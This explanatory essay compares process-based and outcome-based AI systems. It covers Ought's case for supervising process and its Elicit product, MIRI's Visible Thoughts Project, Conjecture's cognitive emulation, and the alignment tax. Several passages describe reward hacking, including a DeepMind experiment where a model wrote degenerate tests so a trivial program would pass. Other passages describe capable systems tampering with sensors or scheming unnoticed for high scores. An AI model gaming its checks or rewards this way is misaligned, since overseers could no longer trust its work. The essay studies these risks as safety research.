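# Safety-motivated bets on process-based AI systems and how they fared competitively

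## Process-based systems and what staying competitive means

A process-based AI system works in steps that people can understand, and its builders judge whether each step is sound, regardless of the final result. In an outcome-based system, the builders adjust the parts by how good the final result is and accept whatever the parts end up doing to produce it. Most modern machine learning is closer to outcome-based. In the early 2020s, a few AI safety groups bet on process-based systems. They expected these systems to be safer, since training on results can teach a system to fake good results, and they hoped the systems could keep up with the rest of the field.

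### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts each weight to make the correct tokens more probable. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for. The finished network continues text well but may not answer questions well. For example, it may follow a medical question with five more medical questions.

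A second phase turns the network into an assistant. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, lists the stages that OpenAI and its main rivals used at the time. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

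In reinforcement learning the model produces something, receives a number called a reward, and has its weights shifted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Where a task takes several actions, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write in essentially this form:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

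Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first action, $r_2$ is the reward for the second, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum credits an early action with every reward that follows it. If a search query leads to a well-liked answer ten steps later, training makes similar queries more likely, regardless of why people liked the answer.

This allows reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the training measure without doing what its designers wanted to reward. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a program could pass them by always returning that output.

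End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve one final measure. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, illustrates it with MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert strength at Go, chess and shogi without studying human games. MuZero has three networks. The first turns the position into an internal state, the second predicts how that state changes after a move, and the third estimates how good the state is and which move to play. Training tunes all three jointly to raise the expected reward and to agree with one another. It doesn't require the internal state to match anything a person would recognise as a board, so a person may not be able to interpret the second network's predictions, even though it serves as a model of the game.

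### The spectrum, with iron supplements

In a 2022 essay for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun described process-based and outcome-based systems as two ends of a spectrum. Their running example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements.

1. Pin down the question: which kind of iron, what benefit, and how the answer will settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
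3. Check each paper. Does it address this question, in people like me? Is it a randomised trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? Is the risk of bias tolerable?
4. Drop every paper that fails a check.
5. Summarise what is left. If nothing is left, loosen the question and search again.

Task decomposition means splitting a long task into short subtasks that make sense on their own, as this list does. Factored cognition is the much bolder hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be split into small subtasks that a worker can do with little knowledge of the whole. Systems that decompose tasks are often built as language-model programs, which are ordinary code that calls a language model for individual steps and combines the answers.

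In the process-based version of the iron review, the builders make a separate component for each kind of step. Someone who knows how to search the medical literature trains the search component on examples of good queries and corrects its bad ones, and someone who understands trial design does the same for the bias check. Nobody adjusts the search component based on whether readers liked the final summary.

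In the outcome-based version, one network takes the question and returns an answer, and it learns how to retrieve papers as part of the same end-to-end training. Ideally the training signal would be whether the iron helped, but that takes months to find out and few people would report it, so the developers would probably use a proxy such as readers' ratings. If readers rate confident answers more highly, training favours whatever retrieval leads to confident answers, and the system has no separate search step where a reviewer could catch the problem.

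Many designs fall between these. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, kept recognisable steps but learned which queries to write from people's ratings of the final answers. A search engine could judge results by understandable questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and leave only the weighting of those questions to a small network fitted to user scores. Ought expected most systems to end up in the middle. It also conceded that every neural network is outcome-based on the inside, since each layer uses whatever numbers make the whole network work. So even the purest process-based system has opaque pieces, but each must be small enough that someone can say what it is for and check whether it does it.

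Outcome-based and process-based systems differ partly in when their decisions are evaluated. In Ought's example of a business adviser, the outcome-based version learns from the decisions that made money, while the process-based version learns from the decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves beforehand.

### Three things people call "process"

Ought defines a process-based system as one that breaks its task down in an understandable way and has its reasoning steps directly supervised. Models that write out their reasoning are often called process-based too. A system can have any one of these three features without the other two.

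**A system can be assembled from understandable steps** without training any model on the quality of those steps. For example, the five-step iron review could be written as a language-model program in which each step sends an off-the-shelf chatbot a short instruction, and the checks require only a yes or no. Anyone can read the code and see what each call is for, but the chatbot may itself have been trained heavily on results.

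**Training feedback on each step.** Now suppose a single model handles the whole iron question. It issues searches and opens papers without a word of explanation, and a medical librarian grades every search, with those grades as the training signal. This is step feedback, which machine-learning papers call process supervision. The alternative is answer feedback, or outcome supervision, where the signal depends only on the final answer. The librarian's model gets step feedback although nobody assembled it from parts and it writes no reasoning. (Most research on step feedback does use written reasoning, because people can grade sentences far more easily than a network's internal numbers.)

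A reward model can score every step of a solution and still be trained only on outcomes. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of reward model that both scored each line of a solution. They trained the process reward model on human labels that marked the first line containing a major mistake. For the outcome reward model, they gave every line the same label, based only on whether the final answer was correct. A person grading steps can also give outcome feedback, by approving a step because it worked out afterwards.

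A language model's chain of thought is the text it produces before its answer. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. A reasoning model asked about iron might write two pages on anaemia, absorption and side effects before its answer. If the developers rewarded only the answer, those two pages are a by-product of outcome-based training, however methodical they look.

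Uesato and colleagues made this point early. All their models wrote out their reasoning, including those trained only on final answers. One model trained only on final answers was given a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning relied on the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers also warned that the written steps need not match what the network computes internally.

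The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to close that gap with its Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2021). The project asked writers to play the game master in text adventures and to write down the thoughts behind each passage of story before the passage itself. The target was about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each, or some 30 million words in all. MIRI hoped that a model trained on them would produce thoughts that shaped the story. If so, the story should change to match when an operator changes a thought. Written reasoning would pass this test only if it helped produce the answer.

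Much of the later disagreement about process-based AI arises because people use the term in these three different senses. Leading laboratories now sell reasoning models, which someone can count as a success for the idea if "process" means visible reasoning. Someone who takes it to mean supervised steps may see the same models as the result of outcome-based training that happens to produce text.

### The alignment tax

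The alignment tax is any performance, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. According to Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version if there is no tax, and the safe version is useless if the tax is at its maximum. Between these extremes, developers can accept the tax or try to reduce it. Most of the process bets were attempts to reduce it by making a safer design good enough that developers would give up little by choosing it.

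Leike splits the tax into lost performance, extra development cost and delay before release. Lost performance can be measured in money as the cost of the extra computation the safer model needs to catch up. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, its running cost doubles, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four tries on one task in ten, the tax is 30% by the same count, though Leike puts it at 40%, apparently including the first try. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models cheaply. The tax can also be negative. InstructGPT had gone through the second phase of training, and on prompts from OpenAI's users, evaluators preferred one version's answers to those of a GPT-3 base model more than a hundred times its size.

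One likely source of the tax for process-based training is that if people reward only the steps they understand, the system won't learn good steps that they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a possible drawback of their own method and discuss an example from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only later that it was brilliant. A judge grading moves one at a time would probably have marked it down.

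*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax mathematically. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a network's internal activity, and measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the capability directions span. The tax rate runs from 0, where developers can add safety without affecting capability, to 1, where they can't. This definition fits a single network that developers adjust toward safer behaviour. It doesn't obviously apply to a choice between one big network and a program made of many small calls, so discussions of process-based systems have to rely on the informal sense of the term.

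### Three yardsticks

People who ask whether process-based AI stayed competitive may be asking about any of three things.

The narrowest sense of staying competitive is performance on the same task. To measure it, an evaluator gives a process-based system and an outcome-based one the same questions and budget, then compares their answers. This is the cleanest test and the closest to what Leike means by a performance tax.

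Staying competitive can also mean surviving as a product or a company. Customers care about price, speed and convenience as well as accuracy, and some will pay for an answer they can trace to its sources even when a rival's is slightly better. A company can also survive by quietly dropping the method it was founded on, so its survival is evidence for the method only if the product still uses it.

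The last is adoption by the leading laboratories. It matters most for the original safety goal, since Ought wanted most systems to be largely process-based by the time AI transforms the world, and a successful niche product wouldn't achieve that. Adoption can also be a misleading sign, because a laboratory may use step feedback purely to get better scores and keep training for outcomes everywhere else.

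*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) instead divides competitiveness by how well a system performs, how much it costs and how soon it can exist. These properties of the system help explain why a design wins or loses on the measures above. Which property matters most depends on the contest. In a pure race to be first, Kokotajlo notes, a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. Some uses involve very little competition. Leike argued that for AI doing alignment research, a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

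### The main bets

- **November 2021:** MIRI launches the Visible Thoughts Project with $1.2 million in prizes and funding. It closes the project in May 2024, and MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that neither the dataset nor a leader to build it had materialised while the field moved on.
- **2022:** Ought publishes its case for supervising process while building Elicit, an AI research assistant.
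- **February 2023:** Conjecture, a London alignment company, announces *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a plan for AI that reasons in human-like, understandable ways and stays within human-level ability.

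## Ought's case for supervising process

Ought made its case in two posts in April 2022. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Stuhlmüller and Byun, set out the reasoning, and *Elicit*, published four days later, described how Ought's research assistant would apply it. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that their essay contained "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit for anything new to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher whose team later that year compared feedback on each step of a maths solution with feedback on the final answer.

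### Roots in factored cognition

Stuhlmüller came from Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab and founded Ought to find ways to use machine learning for deliberation. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, funded its early work, as did a separate grant from Christiano, who also sat on Ought's board.

In a May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller contrasted external supervision, where trainers check only what a system produces, with internal supervision, where they also check how it thinks. He argued that whether a system is aligned depends on what it is trying to do, which external supervision controls only indirectly. Under internal supervision, any bad result would have to come from a chain of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better starting point.

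A system that imitates human reasoning might never surpass it, and Ought relied on Christiano to address this problem. In 2014 he had proposed an AI system that picks whichever action its overseer would rate most highly on reflection. The process-based business adviser works roughly this way. But the overseer has to be able to tell good actions from bad ones, which gets hard once the system is more capable than the overseer. Christiano's remedy, called amplification, is to give the overseer many helpers.

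Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains amplification with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about supersymmetry, a theoretical physics topic she has never heard of. She can't learn enough in that time, but she can give tasks to 100 copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but from her perspective the answers arrive immediately. If every copy can call on 100 more, two levels give her 10,100 copies and a third brings the total to over a million. If the factored cognition hypothesis is right, enough of these short efforts can combine into an understanding of the physics.

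Ought planned to start with human workers, each given one question in a separate workspace and about 15 minutes to answer it, take notes or pass sub-questions to other workers. Workers would have to write down everything they passed to one another, so no hidden understanding could build up during the task. Ought would record the workers' actions and train a model to imitate them.

The number of workspaces grows exponentially with the number of levels, so nobody could run a deep tree directly. In Christiano's scheme, developers train a fast network to answer as a small tree would, build the next tree from copies of that network, and repeat. Training the network to imitate the tree is called distillation, and it weakens the link to process supervision. In notes he added later, Stuhlmüller pointed out that the network would copy only the tree's questions and answers, not its individual reasoning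 steps, so developers would need another way to check what went on inside it. He also thought the training would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive. He said factored cognition is a question about whether thinking can be split up, and doesn't make an AI system safe by itself.

Stuhlmüller also acknowledged hard cases. A student who solves a problem halfway through a maths textbook has spent weeks building up concepts from the earlier chapters. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to write those concepts down and pass them around, and he said it wasn't clear to him how they could. Ought later ran experiments with human participants. By 2022 it was using language models as the workers, and it described them as barely good enough to replace people hired online.

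### Tasks without outcome data

Ought's argument about capability starts from which tasks are easy for machine learning. Stuhlmüller had observed in an earlier talk that developers could train a system only where they had a clear metric or could easily give feedback on its outputs. This favours tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos, persuading someone in a short conversation or designing toxic molecules. Ought wanted AI to be at least as helpful with policy, planning, alignment research and forecasts that span decades. It described this aim as better "differential capabilities", meaning faster progress on some abilities than on others.

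The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the most important questions take years or decades to resolve, so developers can't collect enough outcomes to train on. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over 30 years yields one result, 30 years late.
2. People can split such questions into short tasks that make sense on their own.
3. People can demonstrate those short tasks and judge whether a model has done them well.
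4. Sound steps, properly combined, produce an answer worth trusting.

If all four premises hold, process supervision can train AI for questions where outcome supervision can't. The first premise is sound, but it rules out only training on the real outcomes of those questions. A developer could still train a model on tasks with fast results and hope the skill carries over, or train it on experts' ratings of finished forecasts. Ought's conclusion holds only if both substitutes work badly.

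The second premise is factored cognition, which Ought called the fundamental problem in building process-based systems. Ought said the benefits of these systems depended on solving it.

For the fourth premise, Ought gave examples of people who trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the sediment around them, and they date the sediment by iron-bearing minerals that preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. These are good examples of reasoning without final results, but the parts of the reasoning had been tested against results many times. Engineers test materials and motors, and geologists have checked the magnetic record at many sites. Few steps in a forecast of an AI policy's effects in 2050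 have been tested this way, so a supervisor can approve each step because it sounds reasonable and the conclusion can still be wrong. The argument is therefore weakest for the tasks Ought most wanted to help with.

Errors also compound across steps. If an answer depends on ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Ought knew this and planned to add sanity checks and error-correcting steps that people could follow.

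### No outcome measure to game

The safety argument concerns a future in which AI systems do most economically valuable work, often with no human involved. Ought thought this could take two decades or it could take five. Developers of outcome-based systems can't write down a goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so they have to train on a proxy, which leaves room for reward hacking. A weak system may do little harm that way, but a very capable one will eventually find that the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with the sensors, corrupt an institution or do something else its designers never wanted.

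In a process-based system, developers judge each component only on its own role, so training doesn't push the system toward faking the final result. Ought makes this argument under the heading "safety by construction", but in the text it claims only that such a design may avoid this kind of failure.

At a public question session in August 2022, Ought gave an example of what a component's role might look like. To find out whether a study was double-blind, a system can split the question into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The question about participants can be broken down further into whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and finally whether one particular paragraph says the study used one. A small model can answer that last question with a confidence level and the relevant phrase, and a person can check the answer in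 seconds.

But somebody still has to train the component that reads the paragraph, and that training needs a measure too. If contractors grade its answers, it may learn to write whatever contractors like. Process supervision therefore replaces one broad measure with many narrow ones. The remaining argument for it is that narrow measures should be harder to game than a broad one, and that gaming them should do less damage. Ought supported this by arguing that a well-specified task makes it easier to collect a lot of relevant feedback and to search deliberately for failures, and that a small model is less able to scheme unnoticed.

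Ought applied the same reasoning to inner alignment failures, where a network ends up with aims that its trainers never intended. It thought these failures were most likely in models that can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole new branches of science that people can't follow. Limiting each component's computation and memory would reduce that risk and leave less work for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is doing by examining its internals. Ought called its approach "interpretability-by-construction" because it assembles a large system from small models that people already understand. It didn't expect to eliminate end-to-end training, which it called "ML's magic juice", but thought that any reduction would help.

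Later in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, used the term "process-based supervision" for a different idea. Steven Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) that a system in Karnofsky's version may think for five hours with nobody watching. The safety comes from rewarding each proposed step on how good it looks beforehand and never on what happens afterwards, much as in the method that Farquhar and colleagues later tested. Ought's version instead depends on keeping the unwatched thinking short and simple.

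Byrnes agreed that a system with very little unwatched thinking wouldn't worry him, but he doubted that it could do much useful work. This is the hardest problem for Ought's safety argument, since the limits that make a component easy to trust may also stop it from solving anything difficult. Ought has to answer that many limited components can together solve problems that none could solve alone, so its safety argument depends on factored cognition as heavily as its capability argument does.

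Ought expected the two arguments to merge in the long run. If developers knew only how to build outcome-based systems, those systems would be either useless for most tasks people care about or highly effective at pursuing flawed objectives. Ought meant process-based systems to prevent both problems.

### Two attractors

In this argument, an attractor is a kind of design that is hard to leave once developers have settled on it. Ought thought that process-based and outcome-based systems were both attractors to some degree, but that outcome-based systems were much stronger ones.

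It conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. Take the process-based iron review. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights that the builders reach by training each component for its own job, and $L(\theta)$ for the whole system's error on the chosen metric when its weights are $\theta$. Then

$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta) \le L(\theta_0)$$

because $\theta_0$ is itself one of the settings to choose from. A developer who starts from the understandable version and adjusts all the parts together can therefore usually lower the error, at least on the training examples. The cost is that the parts lose their meaning, and after enough adjustment nobody can judge the search component on its searches any more. The inequality doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar questions or on anything that the metric leaves out.

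Moving a system from outcome-based back to process-based supervision is much harder than the reverse, since a developer would have to give up performance and redesign the parts. Ought expected strong pressure, at some point, to tune most digital systems on outcomes, and thought that better process-based systems would weaken that pressure.

It also described how an advanced process-based system might resist:

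1. One component suggests actions and explains why each would be good for the system.
2. It suggests changing some of the search component's weights, only because the change improves the overall results.
3. Another component, whose job is to catch mistakes before they matter, reviews the suggestion.
4. The reviewer weighs the costs and benefits and rejects the change, because every component must keep a role that makes sense independently of the overall goal.

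This shows that a system could protect its own structure, but it assumes that the builders want it to. One reader asked in reply to the essay why builders would ever add the rule in step 4 when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. Ought had already admitted that its story covers only individual systems and needs a fairly clear line between components with and without a role of their own.

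The same reader suggested an economic reason why process-based systems might win. A company could train one network to turn a robot arm's camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network and reuse both in many other products, which would spread the cost of training them. Another reply pointed out that a system tuned only for results may misbehave in unfamiliar situations, and that its owners would care about this even if they never thought about catastrophe. Both reasons are better than the one about the self-protecting reviewer because they give developers something to gain. But neither secures the safety benefit, since a company can reuse a vision network without understanding it.

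Ought saw work on process-based systems as urgent because it thought developers could easily drift into outcome-based designs but would struggle to leave them. If so, the work is most valuable before developers settle into those designs.

### Why Ought built a product

Ought was a nonprofit and didn't need a commercial success. It built Elicit because it didn't expect safety alone to persuade other developers to adopt process-based systems. It wanted an "existence proof" that such a system could be the better way to do certain complex tasks, so that others would copy the approach out of self-interest. Ought was trying to make the alignment tax zero or negative in at least one market.

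Having a product also helped Ought's research. In its early experiments on factored cognition, Ought chose more or less arbitrarily whether people would reason about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether decomposition had failed or they had picked the wrong task. A product's users brought real tasks and could judge the reasoning, which mattered because a method based on steps that people endorse needs people who care about good reasoning.

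Academic researchers fit that description, and they already had a written process to copy in the systematic review, which follows explicit rules for finding, screening and combining studies so that another team could repeat it. There was also demand. Before Ought launched its literature review tool, about 30% of the researchers who signed up for Elicit said they most needed help with literature review.

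The tool combined about ten subtasks, including ranking papers, summarising each abstract as a one-sentence answer to the user's question, identifying randomised trials, extracting details such as the sample and the intervention, and searching later papers for criticism of the methods. Ought studied how experts worked and built a component for each step, rather than training a network on finished reviews to produce similar ones.

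Getting one step right took a lot of work. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that wrote the one-sentence answers, sometimes made things up even when given the whole abstract. Ought trained it on examples of good answers, which made the sentences clearer and more relevant but at first also made fabrications more common. Better data then reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, a rate Ought called "obviously still unacceptable". Every new step needed its own examples, test cases and contractors. A rival that trains end to end skips most of this work, and Ought accepted that it could compete only if adding a new workflow became almost effortless.

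Ought set two tests of success for Elicit. It should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, and do so as a scalable system with understandable steps and a supervised process. Ought called these goals "fundamentally intertwined" but knew they could conflict. It might learn nothing about alignment from building the features that helped users most, and the best fix for a product problem might sometimes be a bigger model. Ought said it had to manage this tension actively, and that being a for-profit company would probably make good choices harder.

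A good research assistant also risked speeding up AI development in general. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to do that, it should be just as useful for safety research. Ought said it would focus on safety researchers so that their work would benefit more, but admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well.

### What Ought expected

Several of the essay's claims are specific enough to compare with later events.

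- Process-based systems were ahead in 2022. Most systems in use contained little machine learning and used it for small, understandable jobs such as ranking search results. This counts ordinary software as process-based. Within machine learning, Ought conceded, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones in vision and language, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive on standard benchmarks.
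- The contest was still open. DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and their researchers tended to prefer outcomes even where they worked worse. Impressive results from process-based feedback might change those habits, and transparency laws might help.
- Trouble with early advanced AI would probably make it clear that supervising process was better. People would then be likely to switch for the most important and high-stakes uses, provided that process-based systems were a realistic option.
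- The know-how therefore had to exist before the trouble came.
- A complete victory wasn't necessary. If most systems were largely process-based around the time AI transformed the world, with small amounts of outcome-based training, "we're likely in good shape".

The expected switch depends on outcome-based training causing problems that are serious enough to change minds but mild enough to recover from. The problems must also be easy to trace to that training and hard to fix by simpler means, since a developer who can patch the outcome measure has little reason to replace the whole design.

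Ought set yearly milestones for Elicit. In 2022 it would be the best literature review assistant and demonstrate complex automated reasoning through decomposition. In 2023 it would automate many research workflows, including exploration, planning and reading. In 2024 users would automate their own workflows, and from 2025 Elicit would transform any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions. Only the 2022 milestone included decomposition, so Elicit could meet the later ones without being process-based.

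## Conjecture's cognitive emulation and what became of it

Ought hoped that many small, understandable parts could together solve problems that no single person could. Conjecture's design, called cognitive emulation (CoEm), was also meant to have understandable parts, but the whole system would stay at roughly human ability, where people could oversee it with the laws and institutions they already use on one another.

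Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, the company grew out of EleutherAI, an open-source community that Leahy and Black had helped start in 2020. EleutherAI had released GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the largest open-source language models of their day, so Conjecture's founders were very familiar with the standard way of building models when they proposed to abandon it.

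### The proposal of February 2023

Conjecture presented cognitive emulation (CoEm) as a way to build AI whose abilities its developers can predict and limit. It said a CoEm should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company put off the harder problem of making a very powerful AI want what people want.

Conjecture wanted "logical, not physical" emulation, which copies the steps of a person's reasoning rather than scanning a brain and simulating its neurons. Suppose an accountant checks an expense claim by comparing each receipt with company policy, adding up the allowed items and flagging anything odd. A CoEm would go through the same checks, and either a neural network or ordinary code could do each one. The results had to match what the human reasoning would produce, and nothing unexplained could happen in the background unless the builders had marked where.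 Conjecture compared this second condition to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors by default. A Rust programmer who switches off that protection has to label the code "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look.

Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust a CoEm because they could inspect and understand it. A simulated brain, by contrast, is as opaque as any neural network, so people who trust one are trusting the copying process.

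Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. Most of modern machine learning counts as Magic, and so does a lot of human intuition. Developers usually make a model more capable by adding more Magic. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some, but it wanted builders to use as little as possible and to keep track of where and why they used it.

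Conjecture also hoped to limit what a system could do by keeping track of Magic. Developers can forecast how a language model's overall prediction error will fall as they make it larger. Conjecture objected that these forecasts don't show which abilities the model will gain, and that people were still finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. A developer who relies on such forecasts may not notice when the next model crosses from harmless to dangerous. Developers who deliberately build each ability from parts they understand are more likely to know the limits of what the system can do.

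Conjecture preferred the human range of abilities because people have long experience of what other people can and can't do, not because it thought human minds were especially safe. Companies, for instance, write their rules assuming that one employee can't read every colleague's email overnight. Rules that rely on such limits could still work for a CoEm, but they might fail for an AI with much greater abilities.

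This reasoning led to a test. If CoEms replace some of the people in any arrangement, it should keep working, and its behaviour shouldn't change drastically. In a loan office, for example, one clerk might check incomes, another might check credit histories and a manager might sign off. If a CoEm took over from the first clerk, the office should run much as before, and the CoEm should make the kinds of mistakes that the manager knows how to catch. Conjecture said that a system that fails the test may be only "slightly fancier unaligned AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above the human level.

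Accuracy isn't enough to pass the test, since an AI that outperformed the clerk by strange methods could fail. But an observer can watch only a limited number of loan applications, and an opaque model could behave like a clerk for months and then do something no clerk would. Passing the test is therefore good evidence only if the builders also understand how the system works.

Conjecture also wanted CoEms to accept new goals easily, as people do. Speedrunners, for example, put enormous effort into finishing video games as fast as possible, even though the time they are trying to lower is a fairly arbitrary number. Conjecture expected to reproduce this flexibility without the human emotions and desires that accompany it, because it thought builders could mostly separate the two. The proposal relies heavily on that separation, but Conjecture gave little argument for it.

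If all this worked, careful users would have powerful assistants that stayed within known limits. They could use these assistants to speed up research on aligning much stronger systems, and so end the period of greatest danger. Conjecture said that CoEms wouldn't prevent misuse.

Conjecture also acknowledged that CoEm was "a slower path to get to AGI" and so carried an alignment tax, at least in time. It compared Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Deep Blue took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker, and Conjecture accepted that CoEm resembled it in this respect. Conjecture kept most of the technical details private because it thought other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

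### Macros and a human in the loop

Conjecture first outlined the design that July in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The system would draw on a library of "macros", stored procedures that each do one task at a human level. Efficient models trained for specific purposes would support the macros, and builders would use large language models sparingly. If a user needed something new, such as matching invoices to orders, a person would work with the system to build a module for it. Conjecture hoped to move on to harder and more complex workflows.

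The outline ruled out four common practices:

- making a single model ever more intelligent
- letting AI agents act on their own, singly or in swarms
- relying on large black boxes
- training a system end to end to choose its own actions, since nobody understands what goals that process produces

Users would be able to read how a CoEm handled a task, edit its method and correct its errors. Conjecture compared its approach to that of the Wright brothers, who focused on a glider that a pilot could control and left the engine for later. It likened a language model to an engine and its own work to building the aeroplane around it.

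The plan depended on a form of factored cognition, in which human reasoning would be split into explicit modules for any task a person can do. This was in one way easier to achieve than Ought's version, since a CoEm had to reach only human ability. But Ought could use any decomposition that worked, while Conjecture wanted the steps that people actually take, which people often can't describe. One chess player who replied to the February proposal described looking only a few moves ahead and relying mostly on an intuition for good positions that couldn't be conveyed in words. To this player, AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. A system that was good at chess for human reasons might therefore contain a lot of Magic, so the goals of imitating people and minimising Magic can conflict.

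Leahy (2024) made the commercial case for CoEms in *2 Years*. A CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but if someone gave it ten simple tasks, it would do all ten in order every time. Leahy thought businesses wanted this reliability and had little use for a brilliant but unpredictable chatbot. Conjecture was splitting tasks into basic building blocks, then using fine-tuning, synthetic training data and supporting code to make combinations of language models and software that, Leahy wrote, could do each block with "perfect accuracy".

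He added that a CoEm able to do a task once could repeat it any number of times without a fault. That is a very strong claim, since even a system that works 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without an error. Ordinary code can meet Leahy's standard on a well-defined task, but a language model reading messy documents would normally make some mistakes. Leahy gave no test results to support the claim.

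### The roadmap of December 2024

Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave the fullest account of the plan in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They treated AI as a software engineering problem. They argued that what people want from AI is a way to run "cognitive programs", meaning instructions that someone could write on a sheet of paper and give to an intern but couldn't yet express in ordinary code.

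To show what was wrong with current methods, Leahy and Alfour retold a former Oracle programmer's story about the company's database. Its code runs to millions of lines, and nobody understands all of it. Whenever programmers change a line, they run millions of tests, which takes days, and then deal with the thousands that fail. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle's programmers can at least test a piece of code by itself, while nobody knows how to do that with a piece of a neural network. Improving a model's results on one evaluation may also worsen its results on another, and developers can't predict when this will happen.

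Leahy and Alfour also thought that AI had removed a natural limit on how far a team could get without understanding its software. With conventional software, a team that doesn't understand its code eventually can't extend it, because every new feature breaks something else. But a team can give neural networks new abilities by adding data and computing power, without understanding them any better than before. This is a good reason to worry about safety, but it also puts Conjecture at a competitive disadvantage, because a company that insists on understanding each new ability accepts a limit that its rivals don't.

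The roadmap had five phases, and Conjecture worked on several of them at once.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational infrastructure | Make it easy to write and run programs that call language models | Tactics, open to outside users |
| 2. Cognitive language design | Create a programming language designed around such calls | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Cover many more tasks of similar difficulty without losing oversight | Some debugging tools, not yet released |
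| 4. Vertical scaling | Handle harder tasks by controlling what a model learns | Internal research on fine-tuning |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that reason as people do | Internal work, mostly undescribed |

Tactics was an online service for writing and hosting language-model programs. A complete program could be a single line:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
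```

The `$do` command sends the text in quotation marks to a language model. The program stores the reply, such as "chinchilla", under the name `selected_animal`, and later lines can use it like any other value. Other software could call the program over the internet as soon as its author had written it, and Tactics handled the database, logins and extra capacity for busy periods. Leahy and Alfour wrote that these chores had held back their researchers more than a shortage of ideas had.

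A Tactics program has one of the properties that Conjecture asked for in 2023. Readers of the code can see where it calls on Magic, because the `$do` command marks the place much as Rust's "unsafe" label does. But a programmer could put as much as they liked inside that command, from a request for a fluffy mammal to a request for a complete plan to merge two companies. Tactics let customers assemble a system from understandable steps, but it left them to choose both the steps and the outside language model that carried them out.

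CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics, was Conjecture's own programming language, and Tactics users could try it. Leahy and Alfour described it as halfway between an ordinary programming language and a language for writing prompts. They modelled it on Ltac, a language for building proofs in the Coq proof checker. Ltac's `try` command attempts a proof step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. In most other languages, a programmer would have to save and restore that state by hand.

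This sort of control is useful with language models because any call may fail. Leahy and Alfour wanted it to be easy for a program to do things like these:

- apply the same procedure to a folder of files or to 20 websites and combine the results by meaning
- choose the most relevant procedure for a situation, within set limits
- review its own recent steps and stop until a person has looked at them

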